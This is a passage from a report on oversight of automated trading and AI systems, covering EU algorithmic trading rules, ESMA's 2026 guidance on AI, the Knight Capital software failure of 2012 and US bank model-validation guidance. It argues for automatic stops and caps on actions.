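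Under Article 5, a person designated by senior management must authorise the deployment or "substantial update" of a trading system, algorithm or strategy. This rules out promotion by a script alone, which the AI Act leaves room for. For each material change to the software, the firm must also record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. Article 11 requires a designated person to review any material change to the production environment before it is made, in more depth for larger changes.

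Article 5 does not specify what evidence the approver must read, and it does not require her to be independent of the trading desk. It also applies only to algorithms that lead to order execution. If a model only recommends trades and a person places them by hand, the firm can deploy it without this approval.

Article 8 requires the firm to set limits before deployment on the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades, the number of venues it uses, the positions it builds up, and the price, value and number of its orders. These limits cap the damage the algorithm can do, whereas a canary release limits the share of traffic a new model handles. According to the regulation's preamble, limits should be cautious and monitoring closer even when the algorithm has already worked well on another venue. Article 8 lets the firm decide when to raise the limits.

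### Limits, alerts and the stop

Once the algorithm is running, Article 15 requires automatic checks on every order before it leaves the firm. These checks block orders with an unusual price, value or size, and limit the number of messages the firm can send. Another check counts how often a strategy repeats, and after a set number of repetitions the trading system must be "automatically disabled until re-enabled by a designated staff member".

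That rule is very close to quarantine, since software takes the system out of service and only a person can put it back. However, the trigger is a count of actions rather than a quality score, and Article 15 doesn't require a diagnosis before the restart. ESMA, in guidance discussed below, expects firms to have written procedures for what happens after such a stop.

Under Article 16, the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk function that does not report to that trader must both watch trading in real time. Alerts must reach them within five seconds of the triggering event. Article 12 requires a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders. Compliance staff must have access to it or be in contact at all times with someone who does, so a person outside the trading desk can raise the alarm and get a response.

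The kill functionality cancels orders that are still waiting, but it cannot undo completed trades, and a faulty algorithm could keep sending new orders. Article 14 therefore requires fallback arrangements for shutting down the algorithm without disrupting the market and for managing any remaining orders and positions. The firm must document these arrangements and test them every year.

Article 9 requires firms to validate their algorithms, approval process and fallback arrangements every year. The risk management function writes the validation report, internal auditors check it if the firm has any, and senior management approves it. The firm must correct any deficiencies it finds. As part of the validation, the firm tests whether its systems and controls can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

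### What ESMA expects when the algorithm uses AI

ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) explains how supervisors should read these rules. It treats any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance as a material change. Examples include retraining a machine-learning component, replacing a data feed and changing the logic of the kill switch. Like CERRE, ESMA warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

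The briefing also distinguishes two kinds of limit. A *soft block* warns traders as an order approaches a limit, and they may override it. They cannot override a *hard block*, even with a colleague's consent, and any change to its settings should involve the risk and compliance functions. The benefits office could likewise let engineers adjust the threshold for their own alerts but not the one for quarantine.

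According to ESMA, AI-based trading is not currently a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the stop requirement in Article 14 does not apply to it. The older trading rules apply instead, although they do not mention AI. ESMA wants supervisors to check whether firms consider AI in the yearly validation, and expects firms to be able to explain how it affects their algorithms' decisions. It notes that some firms use neural networks or generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional software then turns into orders, often without a person in between. The limits on orders should account for the full range of those signals.

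It is unclear how common AI is in algorithmic trading. ESMA (2026) referred to its "extended use" there when announcing the briefing. Yet ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), a survey of 728 firms, counted 836 uses of AI, live or in development, of which only 10 were in algorithmic trading and 3 in high-frequency trading. The survey counted uses rather than trades, and only 8 respondents were Dutch and 10 German, so it could have missed a few firms that trade heavily with AI.

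### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because of one faulty software installation. The software was not AI, but its failure is unusually well documented. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the sequence of events. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

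Knight's order router split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg kept sending child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. In 2012 its engineers wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the flag (a yes/no marker on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on.

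| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 27 July 2012 | Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. |
| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | An internal system began to send e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened and acted on none. |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opened. Seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept sending child orders. |
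| At the opening | Senior staff saw a large position growing in an account with a $2 million limit. Nothing connected that limit to the router. |
| The next 45 minutes | Staff searched for the cause while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven correct servers, and Power Peg started there too. |

By the end, 212 small customer orders had produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight had bought $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and sold short (sold without owning) $3.15 billion in the other 74. Its trading also moved prices for everyone else, with 37 stocks changing in price by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them.

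The fault was in the installation. The new code worked wherever Knight had installed it, so having a person approve the code would not have prevented the loss. The SEC concluded that a written procedure for a second person to check the installation could have done so. Running the hash check described for the benefits office's chatbot on each machine would also have found the eighth server. Installing the code in stages probably revealed little, because few if any orders would have used the flag before the exchange's programme started on 1 August.

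The e-mails gave Knight 89 minutes' warning, but the firm had not designed them as alerts, no one was assigned to read them, and staff generally did not. They mentioned a function Knight had abandoned nine years earlier, which should have puzzled anyone who read them.

### The rollback that spread the fault

Engineers who roll back a new release during an incident usually expect to return to a system that worked. Knight's old code had worked in July, when no orders had the reused flag. On 1 August flagged orders kept arriving, and the flag made the old code run Power Peg. If the router spread orders evenly, the rollback raised the share of flagged orders that went wrong from one in eight to all of them. The SEC does not say when the rollback happened, so how much of the loss it caused is unknown.

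Knight restored the old code without restoring the old meaning of the flag. Alenezi describes this danger when he treats a model and its input definitions as a single unit. Knight could have avoided the problem by first testing the rollback with flagged orders, or by rejecting those orders until engineers understood the fault.

Disconnecting the router would have been safer than either repair, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do so. The router had no automatic stop, and the firm's main risk-monitoring screen did not raise alerts or display the limits. Yet Knight already had software elsewhere that shut down certain strategies when their losses passed a limit.

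Bought and sold positions together came to $6.65 billion. If they grew evenly over the 45 minutes, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, and a stop would have saved roughly $170,000 for each second of trading it prevented.

| Trading stops after | Position | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 seconds, at the $2 million limit | $2 million | $0.14 million |
| 5 seconds | $12 million | $0.9 million |
| 2 minutes | $296 million | $20 million |
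| 10 minutes | $1.5 billion | $102 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The early figures are probably too high, because the rollback later sped up the trading and a small position is easier to sell. Even so, if a person had received an alert after five seconds and taken two minutes to act, the loss would have grown more than twentyfold in that time, so an alert cannot replace an automatic stop at this speed.

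In its briefing, ESMA now expects firms to compare the total of the child orders with the parent order, to catch a program stuck in a loop. This check closely fits Knight's fault. Knight's 212 small orders led to trades in an average of 1.9 million shares per order, so almost any such check would have stopped them.

### A rule that Knight had already certified

A US rule adopted in 2010 already required brokers such as Knight to block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset capital limits. In 2011, Knight's compliance department led an assessment that found the firm's controls satisfactory. It mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012, the chief executive signed the yearly certificate, which because of a drafting error mentioned only "processes" to comply with the rule.

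Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether other systems could send wrong orders. After the larger loss, it paid $12 million to settle SEC charges, the first the agency had brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

The EU's yearly validation could fail in the same way. ESMA wants firms to assess themselves article by article, which makes it easy to spot a missing control. But a firm can confirm that it has every required control and still overlook a server that none of them covers. Validators should also pick a few plausible faults, such as an incomplete installation, and trace which control would stop each one.

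### How US bank supervisors define validation

Banks also use models whose faults take much longer to show, such as those that estimate whether borrowers will repay. In 2011 the Federal Reserve issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, under which validation needed "a degree of independence from model development and use". Examiners long treated the guidance as if it had the force of law, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

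The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced it on 17 April 2026. Validation now means evaluating whether a model performs as expected, how reliable it is and where its limits are. Validation generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it if the bank considers extra controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The guidance keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get changes made.

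The new guidance puts less weight on where those experts sit in the organisation. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the 2011 text covered separate reporting lines, pay and the authority to challenge developers in detail, while under the new one the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is. Rigour matters more than reporting lines, but a validator whose bonus depends on the release has a reason to be less rigorous.

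The new guidance also has less legal force. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so it covers a large bank's credit-scoring model but not its customer chatbot. It does not call for automatic quarantine. When a model stops performing as expected, the suggested responses are to adjust its outputs, recalibrate it or rebuild it.

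### Why a stop is easier to automate in trading

A broker can see a runaway algorithm within seconds, because exchanges confirm each trade and the firm can add up its positions as they grow. Article 17 of the EU regulation requires firms to be able to calculate their exposure in real time. The benefits office, by contrast, waits six weeks for its audits, and a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. But a subtle fault in a trading model, such as picking slightly poor investments, can take months to distinguish from bad luck and may never bring the model near an order limit.

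Trading also has a fairly clear safe state, which is to send no more orders. The firm still has to manage the positions it holds, and other traders may find it harder to buy or sell if a large firm withdraws. But a ten-minute false alarm usually means some missed trades, while one at the benefits office delays people's payments. A trading firm can therefore set tighter limits and accept more false alarms.

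Finally, the firm can monitor one number, the money at risk, and set a limit on it based on its own capital. It needs no judge model and no weights for privacy or transparency. Someone still has to choose the right number, though. Knight's purchases minus its short sales came to only $350 million, while it had $6.65 billion at stake, so a limit on the difference would have left most of that risk uncounted.

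Few other uses of AI meet all of these conditions, but many could borrow the idea of limiting actions instead of scoring quality. Suppose the benefits classifier normally marks about 1,200 of its 2,000 daily applications as routine. The office could have the software stop the classifier for the day once it has marked more than 1,500 as routine, without waiting for an audit. A chatbot that grants refunds could be limited to a set number and total value of refunds per hour. Such caps catch a sudden excess, but they would miss a classifier that marks the usual 1,200 applications as routine and picks the wrong ones.
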